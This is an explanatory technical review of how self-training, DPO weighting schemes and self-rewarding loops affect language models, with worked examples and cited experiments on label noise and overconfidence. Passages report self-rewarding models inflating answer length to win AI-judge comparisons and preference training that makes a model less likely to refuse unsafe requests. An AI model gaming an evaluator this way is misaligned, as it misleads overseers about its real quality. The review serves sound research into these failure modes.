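He and colleagues also measured how often training on a single problem changes whether the model gets it right. They chose 25 problems at random from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each for 100 passes, with eight samples per pass. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, not a majority vote, so their convergence theorem doesn't apply directly. They checked the result with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

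In 22 of the 25 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether its greedy answer was right. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. With so few problems, the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The direction of change seemed to depend on whether the highest-reward sample was correct. In the two problems that improved, that sample was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong. In the one that got worse, it alternated between right and wrong.

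These changes are compatible with sharpening, because the greedy answer need not be the model's most probable complete response. Suppose a response starts with token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete response has a probability of 0.3. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding chooses A, but the most probable response starts with B. Sharpening can raise that response's probability until greedy decoding produces it, which would look like a correction if the response happened to be right.

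These results all concern one question in isolation. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that when a model trains on many questions, updates from other prompts can correct a wrong majority answer.

### Why the same process can raise accuracy

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the same tendency to explain why models improve without outside feedback. Its premise is that self-training can't create information the model lacks but can make existing information easier to reach. Finding a model's most probable complete response is computationally hard in the worst case, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. A model may therefore assign one response a higher probability than any other and still rarely produce it.

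Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if, on almost all prompts, it gives almost all its probability to the response that the starting model rated highest. They prove that two kinds of training can sharpen a model. One draws many responses per prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to imitate it. The other is a variant of DPO that fits differences in log-probability between pairs of responses.

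Huang and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the starting model produces its top response often enough for training to find it. The number of samples required grows with the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the top response. If p is one in a thousand on every prompt, that average is 1,000. The DPO variant also requires the top response to be more probable than every other response by some fixed ratio. Both kinds of training require a model class flexible enough to represent the target. In an appendix, they relax the first requirement by accepting responses that are nearly as probable as the top one.

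None of these conditions makes the top response correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a "tacit assumption" that this response contains useful knowledge, and give some evidence for it. They drew 50 samples per prompt from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable sample, which often did better than greedy decoding. For Phi-3.5-mini on competition mathematics, correct responses also tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

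On the 60/40 question, the most probable single response could end in R if W's 60% is spread over many derivations and one derivation of R is unusually probable. A majority-vote reward would then reinforce W, while sharpening towards the most probable text would reinforce R. The reverse can happen too, so neither signal is always safer.

Huang and colleagues keep the reward fixed, using the starting model's log-probabilities throughout. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study repeated rounds in which each new model supplies the next reward. If W and R are each a single response and β is 1, every exact round squares the odds, so W goes from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96%. Their main theorem limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that share is at most about

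(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

n is the number of training pairs per round, and T is the number of rounds. κ₀ is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the starting model gives its top response. c is the lowest probability of any top response across all prompts and rounds, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and its nearest rival. The theorem also assumes that the model class contains the optimum of each round's objective.

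Extra rounds of training can at most halve Fu and colleagues' bound. They emphasise that the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, which they interpret as overcoming a poor starting model. But c covers the starting model as well, so κ₀ can't be greater than 1/c, and the second term in the brackets can't be greater than the first. If the starting model is very unsure on even one prompt, c is small and the first term stays large however long training continues. For a 200-token top response with a probability of seven in ten billion, n would have to exceed a billion for the bound to be informative, if γ and δ are below 1.

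The theorem also defines success as confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that ends up giving W with 99.9% probability satisfies that definition. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds are meant to improve internal consistency rather than match an external preference, but they also call the result "a theoretical safeguard against model collapse". The theorem doesn't support that description if collapse means becoming confidently wrong.

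So the optimistic theories don't conflict with the pessimistic one. They all describe a model concentrating on what it already favours, which improves accuracy only if that favourite is right often enough. Suppose a model answers many questions that each have two possible answers, and gives its preferred answer 60% of the time. If it is well calibrated, the preferred answer is right on 60% of the questions, so a single sample is correct 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. After complete sharpening, the model always gives its preferred answer and accuracy is 60%, the same as a large majority vote without training. Accuracy has risen by eight points, but on 40% of the questions the model now never gives the right answer.

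On a subject where the model is overconfident, training can instead lower accuracy. If the model's preferred answer has the same 60% probability but is right on only 20% of the questions, a single sample is correct 44% of the time before training and 20% of the time after complete sharpening.

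## Should a preference pair count for more when the model is sure of it?

DPO already gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels, as Rafailov and colleagues showed. If m is the margin, a training step on one pair moves the model in the direction

β × σ(−m) × [∇log p(chosen) − ∇log p(rejected)]

The bracketed term raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and the weight σ(−m) scales that change. At a margin of +2, where the model already ranks the pair as labelled, the weight is 0.12. At zero it is 0.50, and at −2, where the model ranks the pair the other way, it is 0.88. The pair at −2 therefore gets about seven times the weight of the pair at +2. This corrects the model where it most needs correcting if the label is right, but teaches it an error if the label is wrong.

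Every pair starts with a margin of zero and therefore a weight of 0.50. Replacing the reference model during training returns both to these values. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 10% of labels flipped for three rounds, replacing the reference model between rounds. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the drop to label errors carried over into each new reference model.

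### How often is the label at fault?

Suppose one answer in every pair is better, 20% of labels are wrong, and the model misranks 30% of pairs, with the two kinds of error independent. Out of 100 pairs, the label alone is wrong on 14, the model alone on 24, and both on 6. The label is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, so DPO's emphasis on them does more good than harm. If the model misranks only 10% of pairs, the label is wrong in 18 of 26 disagreements, so it would be better to trust the model. Weighting pairs by disagreement can't identify those on which both are wrong, which are more common when the model and the labeller tend to make the same mistakes.

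Random label errors partly cancel when many similar pairs appear in the data. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that DPO's ideal margin between answers A and B is log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of labels that favour A. If 90% of careful judges prefer A, that margin is 2.20. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers q to 74% and the margin to 1.05, so the model still prefers A, but less strongly.

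Robust DPO undoes this shrinkage when the developer knows the flip rate ε. Fu and Xue describe it as a debiased loss based on label-flip rates. The standard form is

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss − ε × (loss with the marks swapped)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct labels, so the ideal margin returns to 2.20. The correction applies the same error rate to every pair and doesn't use the model's confidence to identify wrong labels.

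When errors cluster, robust DPO can make the model more confident in a wrong answer. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and 80 of those errors fall on a single subject with 100 labels. Only 20% of that subject's labels favour the better answer, so plain DPO's ideal margin is log(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39. Robust DPO with the correct overall error rate of 10% adjusts that share to (0.2 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2), or 12.5%. Its ideal margin is therefore −1.95, which favours the wrong answer more strongly.

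### Giving less weight to disagreement

Some methods reduce the weight of pairs that the model ranks against the label. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, start from an earlier finding that DPO seldom corrects pairs the model misranks before training, despite the extra weight it gives them. They multiply the loss by a power of the model's probability for the label:

loss = −p^γ × log p, with p = σ(m)

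FocalPO sets γ to 0.05, which changes the weights less than the paper's description suggests. Its gradient formula gives weights of 0.12, 0.47 and 0.71 at margins of +2, 0 and −2. The weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, so FocalPO still gives the most weight to pairs that the model misranks, though it gives less to extreme misrankings.

Liu and colleagues tested FocalPO on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. After adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct won 54.7% of comparisons with FocalPO and 48.2% with DPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 22.5% and 20.6%. Liu and colleagues also tried giving misranked pairs extra weight, and the results were worse than with DPO. But they used an exponent of 1 in that test and 0.05 for FocalPO, so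 the worse results could be due to the direction of the weighting or to its strength. Win rates from an AI judge also don't measure whether training corrected the model's confident mistakes.

One of Qu and colleagues' methods multiplies DPO's loss by σ(m), where m is the margin, which makes the total weight σ(m) × σ(−m). This weight is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.10 at both +2 and −2, so strong disagreement with the preference label counts for no more than equally strong agreement.

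Their main method learns the weighting. A small network receives the pair's margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards, and outputs the numbers a and b in the weight σ(a × m + b). Training the network takes these steps:

1. The program makes a trial update to the language model with the current weights.
2. It takes other pairs from the same noisy dataset, ignores their labels and computes the updated model's own preferences. If the model gives one answer at least a 60% chance of being better, that preference becomes a pseudo-label. The program leaves out the remaining pairs.
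3. It translates the prompts into Chinese and back, and measures how well the model's preferences on the reworded prompts match the pseudo-labels.
4. It adjusts the small network to improve that match, then makes the real update with the new weights.

This resembles Meta Pseudo Labels, but the test in step 3 uses no true labels, so a model that ranks the wrong answer higher under both wordings still passes.

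Qu and colleagues flipped labels at random and trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogues. An AI judge then compared each method's answers with those of standard DPO, with ties allowed. These are the shares of comparisons that each method won:

| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | Summaries, 40% flipped | Dialogue, 20% flipped | Dialogue, 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust DPO | 45.4% | 52.4% | 44.5% | 41.4% |
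| Fixed weight σ(m) | 55.0% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 37.5% |
| Learned weight | 61.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 40.6% |

The learned weights picked out many of the flipped labels. With 20% of summary labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for intact pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% of dialogue labels flipped, the weights barely separated the two groups, averaging 0.52 and 0.50. Random flips are also a favourable test, because they are unrelated to what the model already prefers. Qu and colleagues didn't test the case where the labeller and the model share a mistake, in which the wrong label agrees with the model and may well get a high weight.

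### A weight that lets the model overrule its labels

Suppose a developer wants to train only on pairs that the model ranks confidently, and multiplies DPO's loss by

w = 2 × (σ(m) − 0.5), or 0 if that is negative

where m is the current margin of the model in training. The weight is 0 at a margin of zero and approaches 1 as the margin grows. DPO's own weight falls over the same range. With s = σ(m), their product is (2s − 1)(1 − s), which peaks at s = 3/4, a margin of ln 3 or about 1.10. There the product is one eighth.

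Since every margin is zero at the start of DPO, every weight is also zero, and training never begins. A margin from a separate small model would avoid this, as would a period of ordinary DPO. After such a period, the effect on a pair depends on whether the model agrees with its label:

| | Model agrees (m = 1.1) | Model disagrees (m = −2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right label | strengthens a correct ranking | leaves a mistake in place |
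| Wrong label | strengthens a mistake | preserves a correct ranking |

The weight is the same in both rows because the margin contains no information about whether the label is right. Compared with plain DPO, this weighting protects the model from wrong labels that conflict with its own ranking, but it also loses the benefit of right labels that would have corrected the model.

The labels can even lose all influence over the direction of training. Suppose the model slightly prefers A to B, but 90% of people mark B as better. The labels for B have a negative margin and so get a weight of zero, which leaves only the labels for A, with their positive margin and weight, to affect training. The model's preference for A therefore keeps growing. Negative weights would make this worse, since each label for B would also push the model towards A.

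The fixed weight σ(m) has a milder version of this problem. If the weight follows the current margin, the average push towards A is (2q − 1) × σ(m) × σ(−m), where q is again the share of labels for A. The majority of labels still determines the direction, but the push never reaches zero. With 60% of labels for A, plain DPO settles at a margin of 0.41, while the weighted version keeps strengthening the preference, ever more slowly, until the model is nearly certain of A.

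The next table compares the size of the push on a single pair under each rule.

| Rule | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 1.1 | m = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| FocalPO with γ = 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| DPO times σ(m) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| DPO times 2(σ(m) − 0.5), at least 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

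Robust DPO, DPO and FocalPO all give more weight to preference pairs that contradict the model's ranking than to pairs that agree with it. Multiplying by σ(m) gives both kinds equal weight, and only the last rule gives more weight to pairs that agree.

### What makes a weight safe?

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, give a condition under which weighting does no harm: for a given pair, the weight must not depend on which answer the label favours. A formula from Qu and colleagues shows why. If labels for A have weight g₁ and labels for B have weight g₂, the ideal margin becomes

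log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g₁ / g₂)

When the weights are equal, the second term is zero and the model learns the preference that the labels express. A weight computed from the margin breaks this condition because swapping the chosen and rejected labels changes the margin's sign.

Abas and colleagues add that weights should come from signals that the update isn't also optimising. They warn that weights taken from the policy's own logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, can create a feedback loop in which the model gives larger weights to what it already favours and grows overconfident. The A-and-B example is an extreme case of this loop. One of their remedies is to compute the weights from a frozen or slowly updated copy of the model.

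Their own method breaks each answer into a small graph of claims. It measures how much the graph varies when the program extracts it again, and how unsure a separate checker is about each claim. The average uncertainty of the two answers, u, determines the weight:

w = 1.2 / (1 + u), limited to the range from 0.05 to 1

Because u is an average over both answers, swapping the marks doesn't change the weight. The lower limit keeps every pair in training, and it would also help with the self-computed weight above. With a lower limit of 0.05, the labels for B would have some influence, and they would outweigh the others whenever fewer than about a fifth of the labels agreed with the model.

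Abas and colleagues also bound the bias. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong and no weight is below w_min, the bias is at most (1 − w_min) × ε, up to a constant. With their floor of 0.05, that is 0.95ε, barely smaller than ε. The bound also measures how far weighting moves the result from that of unweighted training. It is zero when every weight is 1, even though unweighted training on wrong labels is itself biased, so the bound is a poor guide to how far the result is from the truth.

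In their experiments on grade-school mathematics, flipping 20% of labels at random lowered the full method's score from 62.8 to 55.9 and DPO's from 58.7 to 47.6. The full method also rewards well-structured reasoning. Without that reward, the weighting alone scored 58.9 on clean labels, almost the same as DPO's 58.7.

### Weighting by probability

Other methods base the weight on the probability of the text itself. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, address the fact that many preference datasets contain answers written by other models, which the model in training would rarely produce. They give more weight to pairs that it might have written:

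loss = −w(chosen) × w(rejected) × log σ(m), with w(y) = exp((1/n) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ))

Here w is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this a reasonable heuristic but shows that a proper correction divides the current model's probability by the starting model's. WPO's weight matches that correction only if the starting model gives all answers equal probability.

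The raw weight is also low on any prompt where the model is generally unsure, even for answers it generated. To correct for this, Zhou and colleagues divide each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities at its position, which is the average probability of a randomly sampled token. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, each has a raw factor of 0.01 and an adjusted factor of 1. On AlpacaEval 2, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 20.6% of comparisons with DPO, 22.0% with raw weights and 24.4% with adjusted ones, so most of the gain came with the adjustment.

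A further experiment used one of the two factors at a time. Weighting by the chosen answer's probability did worse than plain DPO in most settings, while weighting by the rejected answer's probability did about as well as the full method. So the useful part of WPO is the extra weight it gives to labels that reject something the model is likely to write. On the 60/40 question, a pair that rejects the common wrong answer W would get a large weight. This uses the model's confidence to find its likely mistakes, but it depends on the label being right, because a pair that wrongly rejects a correct answer the model usually gives also gets a large weight.

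Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, apply confidence to tokens within an answer. They start from SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses average log-probability and no reference model. In each answer they keep only the tokens whose probability is at or below that answer's average:

loss = −log σ( β × L(chosen) − β × L(rejected) − target )

L is the average log-probability of the kept tokens, and the target is a fixed gap that training tries to exceed. Unlikely tokens tend to have larger gradients, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. They also tend to occur where the model chooses between alternatives. For example, in the number 22, the first digit may be hard to predict and the second easy once the first is known.

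ConfPO trained on 40% to 49% of tokens and raised the Mistral model's win rate from 27.1% to 28.9%. Training on a random selection of the same size lowered it to 23.3%, so the choice of tokens matters. Adding ConfPO's token selection to DPO raised the win rate from 18.1% to 23.3%.

ConfPO's selection can miss a confident mistake. Suppose the model gives a wrong date in a rejected answer a probability of 0.97, while the average for the answer is 0.85. ConfPO drops the date from the loss and trains on surrounding words the model is less sure of. The update may still change the date's probability through shared parameters, but nothing in the loss directly lowers it.

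### Where the lost probability goes

Even with correct human labels and no added weights, DPO can strengthen outputs the model already favours. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. A language model computes a logit for each possible token, then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely alternative gets the largest increase.

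Take four possible tokens and a step of size 1 that adjusts the logits directly:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 71% | 45% |
| B | 25% | 21% | 36% |
| C | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| D | 5% | 1% | 6% |

Pushing down the unlikely token D frees less than four percentage points, yet A gains eleven, because B and C also lose probability. Pushing down A spreads its probability over all the others. Ren and Sutherland prove that the probability of the token pushed down always falls and that of the most probable other token always rises. They also find that the effect tends to be stronger when the rejected token is less likely and when the model's probabilities are more concentrated. This could explain why WPO benefits from rejected answers that the model is likely to write.

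DPO also raises the probability of the chosen answer, which offsets some of this. At the first token where the two answers differ, the upward and downward pushes together change only the logits of those two tokens. After that the texts diverge, so only the downward push acts directly on the rest of the rejected answer. That push also affects other text through shared parameters. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, every response they tracked became less probable during DPO, including responses similar to the chosen one.

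DPO's built-in weight does a poor job of limiting this process. It depends on the margin, so even a rejected answer that was already almost impossible starts with a weight of 0.50. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, finds that the weight often fails to suppress the gradient from such "easy" rejected answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead reduces the gradient when the rejected answer is already very improbable.

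*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how far the probabilities can fall. Two correct answers to a question about how long a printer takes to print 200 pages differed only in wording, and an outside reward model scored the chosen one 0.95 and the rejected one 0.91. DPO lowered the chosen answer's log-probability from −14.3 to −121.5 and the rejected one's from −43.4 to −443.2. The gap between them grew from 29 to 322, which lowers the loss, but the model became far less likely to write either correct answer. MaPPO multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by the difference between the outside scores, here 0.04, and training with it left the chosen answer's log-probability at −10.4.

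*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the same fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and shows that the probability can move to answers with the opposite meaning. As a result, training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less likely to refuse them. The risk is greatest when the model represents the chosen and rejected answers similarly. Filtering out the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented the damage.

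Accurate labels are therefore not enough to stop training from entrenching a model's mistake. Suppose the model from the 60/40 question also gives a third answer, V, in 1% of samples, and a person correctly marks R as chosen and V as rejected. Lowering V's probability can raise the probability of W, the wrong answer that the model already gives most often, even though W is not in the pair. If the dataset also contains a pair that rejects W, training on that pair lowers W's probability directly.

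## What happens when a model chooses the winners in its own preference pairs?

A weight changes how much a preference label counts, but someone else still has to supply the label. In self-rewarding training, the model supplies the label itself by writing several answers to a prompt and ranking them. It then trains on those rankings.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method with Llama 2 70B, which is much larger than most models in this research. They first trained it to imitate 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. A model had written those judgements, and Yuan and colleagues kept the ones that agreed with human rankings. Each round of self-training then went as follows:

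1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5, following a prompt that awards points for qualities such as relevance and usefulness. It does this three times, and the program averages the scores.
4. The program marks the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It drops the pair if their scores are equal.
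5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

Before the first round, the model won 9.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. After two rounds it won 20.4%. It also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. But most of its improvement as a judge came earlier, from training on 1,630 judging examples based on human rankings. Without those examples, it agreed with human rankings on only 65.1% of pairs.

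As the win rate rose over the two rounds, the average length of answers more than doubled, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. In a small blind comparison the researchers themselves also preferred the later versions, so the gain wasn't just a quirk of the AI judge. But the win rate didn't improve on mathematics and logical reasoning, and scores fell on four of five standard tests. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. Yuan and colleagues had expected little improvement on these tests because their training prompts had little to do with them. The scoring prompt may also have contributed, since none of its five points is explicitly for being correct, although the last one mentions expert knowledge.

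Self-rewarding can work for several rounds without making answers much longer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used a length-controlled version of self-rewarding as a baseline, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, while the average answer grew about 6% longer. The last round added only 0.6 points to the win rate.

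### Labels that can't contradict the model

Smaller models are often poor at scoring answers on request, so some methods use the implicit reward instead. One such method, DICE (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*), starts from a model that has already gone through DPO on ordinary preference data. The model samples 16 answers per prompt, and the program pairs the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards.

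This changes what DPO can do. Let m be the implicit reward of answer A minus that of answer B. The loss depends on which answer the label favours:

loss if A is chosen = −log σ(m)

loss if B is chosen = −log σ(−m)

The second loss minus the first is m. If m is 1, for example, the losses are 0.31 and 1.31. Choosing the answer with the higher implicit reward therefore always gives the smaller loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, derive the labelling rule by finding the labels that minimise DPO's loss for the current model.

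Unlike a human label, a label taken from the implicit reward can't contradict the model's ranking. When the model assigns the label, the margin is zero or positive, so the weight is at most 0.50. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model misranks, but no pair counts as misranked when the model's own ranking sets the label.

Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling and training converges. Neither relabelling nor training on the new labels can raise the loss, and the loss can't go below zero. The proof applies only to a fixed set of answers, but in practice each version of the model writes new ones. It also shows only that the loss converges, and the loss is low when the model agrees with its own labels, even if those labels are wrong.

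DICE then makes the current model the new reference model before training, which resets every pair's weight to 0.50. Under the old reference model, pairs with margins of 2 and 0.1 would have had weights of 0.12 and 0.48. Every pair therefore starts with the same weight, whether its self-label is right or wrong and whether the preference is clear or nearly tied.

Because the implicit reward measures the change in a response's probability, the most probable answer doesn't always have the highest reward. Suppose R and W are single responses, and a round of training on human labels raised R from 30% to 40% and lowered W from 70% to 60%. W is still more probable, but R has the higher implicit reward, so DICE chooses R. If the earlier round had instead raised W from 50% to 60%, DICE would choose W. In effect, DICE extends the changes made by the previous round, whether they were good or bad.

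The log-probability reward that Fu and colleagues use is higher for W in both cases. They also replace the hard label with a target margin equal to the difference in log-probability between the two answers. This target is 0.41 for the 60/40 question and 4.60 for a 99/1 question, so a near tie has little effect on the model while a confident mistake has a large effect.

### How much of DICE's gain comes from self-labelling?

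Two rounds of DICE raised the length-adjusted win rate of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 12.7% to 20.7%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, it went from 18.2% to 27.6%. But DICE adds two corrections to the self-labels. It subtracts a length penalty from the implicit reward, and it mixes in some of the original preference data. Chen and colleagues tested these separately in one round with Zephyr:

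| Training pairs | No length penalty | Length penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-labelled only | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| Half self-labelled, half original | 15.9% | 19.0% |

Self-labels without either correction added only 0.6 points. Their chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than their rejected ones, so training mostly taught the model to write longer answers. The model's own reward couldn't have revealed this bias, because the reward contained it. The researchers knew about the problem and corrected for it with the penalty, which removed nearly all of the length difference.

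The implicit reward was still informative. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. When Zephyr instead went through a second round of DPO on the original pairs alone, its win rate fell from 13.4% to 5.0%, which Chen and colleagues attributed to overfitting and increasingly outdated answers. But they saw no further improvement from DICE after three rounds.

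### Repeated self-labelling in smaller models

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test of self-rewarding on Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about 7 billion parameters. In the first stage, each model learned from about 3,400 human-written examples. The second and third stages were rounds of self-labelled DPO, in which the model wrote five answers per prompt, ranked them by implicit reward and trained to prefer the best to the worst.

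These are the average accuracies on five tests, which cover science, common sense, social situations and grade-school mathematics:

| Method | Llama-2, stages 1 to 3 | Llama-3, stages 1 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain self-rewarding | 49.35, 48.00, 40.08 | 80.24, 80.99, 80.71 |
| CREAM | 49.35, 48.83, 50.51 | 80.24, 81.72, 83.37 |
| Outside reward model | 49.35, 58.86, 59.35 | 80.24, 83.09, 82.12 |

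In the last row, a separate reward model chose the winners, with help from the correct answers to the training questions. That raised Llama-2's accuracy by ten points, while plain self-rewarding lowered it by nine. The two runs used the same kind of training, so the difference is most likely due to label quality.

Llama-3's better start delayed the decline from self-labelling but did not prevent it. Its accuracy barely changed over these stages. When Wang and colleagues continued for three more rounds, it fell to 79.32, 75.55 and finally 68.59.

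Wang and colleagues blame overconfident labels. In self-rewarding, the model has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good, and DPO then trains it to separate them. Each version passes these arbitrary preferences on to the next. Their evidence is that successive versions ranked the same answers very differently. They had two versions rank the same five answers to a prompt and calculated the share of the ten pairs that both put in the same order. With plain self-rewarding on Llama-3, this share averaged 0.39 for the first comparison and 0.46 for the next. Two random rankings would average 0.50.

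CREAM uses this agreement rate, C, to soften the labels:

loss = C × (DPO loss) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with the marks swapped)

This is the same as giving each pair a soft label of C instead of 1. With a hard label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the margin is log(C / (1 − C)), which is 2.44 if C is 0.92 and zero if C is 0.5.

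The results were much better than with plain self-rewarding. Llama-2 finished slightly above its starting point, at 50.51, and Llama-3 reached 83.37, higher than with the outside reward model. After three more rounds, Llama-3 was still at 82.73. Part of this gain comes from softening in general, since Llama-3 reached 81.29 and Llama-2 49.95 with a single hand-picked value in place of C.

### Does agreement between versions identify mistakes?

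Agreement between successive versions of the model is a reasonable test for ties. If two answers are about equally good, small changes in the model can reverse their order, so low agreement suggests that the label means little. But the test will probably miss a confident mistake, because a model that firmly ranks W above R before a round of training will probably still do so afterwards, and the two versions will agree.

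Wang and colleagues found that agreement rose to 0.92 with CREAM, but the model still ranked no more than 70% of pairs correctly on the two sets with known labels. That was better than plain self-rewarding, so CREAM did improve the labels, but they were still much less accurate than the agreement rate might suggest.

The agreement rate also can't separate good labels from bad ones within a round, because C is one average for the whole dataset. Pairs get the same soft label whether the two versions agree or disagree on them. When C is 0.92, the ideal margin for a mislabelled pair is still 2.44 in favour of the wrong answer.

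Giving each prompt its own rate might not help much. In the round where the rate averaged 0.92, about 95% of prompts had a rate above 0.8. If the model's ranking accuracy on these prompts was also at most 70%, then at least a quarter of them had both high agreement and a wrong ranking.

An appendix gives the low starting rate as 0.39 in CREAM's own first round of training. Because this is below 0.5, the swapped pair gets the larger weight, 0.61. The ideal margin is therefore −0.45, and the model trains slightly against its own labels. Wang and colleagues consider the rate acceptable and say it doesn't lead to heavy reliance on reversed preferences. But Llama-3 improved by 1.5 points in this round, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from learning the more reliable labels.

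The formula may account for some of the disagreement between the two rankings. In the first round, the earlier version is also the reference model, so all its implicit rewards are zero, and CREAM instead ranks the answers by the log-probability that version gives them. The current version's implicit reward subtracts this same log-probability. An answer that the earlier version found very likely therefore tends to rank high in the earlier version's ranking and low in the current version's, even if both versions would rate its quality the same.

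Wang and colleagues also tried measuring agreement with the outside reward model in the first self-labelled round. This raised Llama-2's average accuracy from 48.8 to 50.2 but made almost no difference for Llama-3. An outside comparison may matter most when the model's own rankings are poor, though one round on two models is weak evidence.

### How reliable is the model as a judge?

A model can also choose winners by responding to a question about each answer, and its accuracy depends heavily on the form of that question. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge prompt and scores each answer by the probability of "Yes". On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known labels, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better answer in 77.7% of pairs with this method, compared with 49.8% when it gave scores out of five. The five-point scale did badly partly because the model often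 gave both answers the same score.

Garg and colleagues used a different prompt for each kind of task. When they deliberately mismatched prompts and tasks, average accuracy fell from 77.7% to 58.4%, and accuracy on mathematics fell from 56.2% to 21.5%. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right, but at 21.5% the model preferred the worse answer in nearly four out of five. Training on those labels would teach it to prefer bad solutions. Being good at a subject didn't guarantee good judgement either, as all the models specially trained for mathematics judged less well than their general-purpose counterparts.

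The judge prompt and the implicit reward often rank the same pair differently. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured this during three rounds of self-rewarding with Mistral-7B. The two signals disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. On RewardBench, the judge prompt was right only about half the time.

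With labels that poor, self-rewarding left the length-adjusted win rate at 10.7% after three rounds, the same as at the start. A consistent bias does not cancel out the way random errors mostly do. When Zhou and colleagues started from the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct, average answer length rose from 1,549 to 2,871 and the raw win rate from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the length-adjusted win rate rose by only half a percentage point.

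Their remedy trains the two signals to agree. For each pair, the program averages the results from four versions of the judge prompt and compares the average with the implicit reward. If one signal gives an answer at least a 70% chance of being better, an extra loss moves the other signal towards it and makes it more certain. DPO then uses only the pairs on which both signals favor the same answer. Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds with this method, compared with 15.9% when a separate reward model supplied the labels.

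Training can make the two signals agree without making them more accurate. Both come from the same network, and the extra loss favors agreement, so a confident mistake in one signal can spread to the other. Zhou and colleagues found no sign of this overall. On RewardBench, labels were more accurate on pairs where the two signals agreed than labels from either signal alone. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, that accuracy increased from round to round. But average accuracy can rise even if both signals are now wrong on a particular subject.

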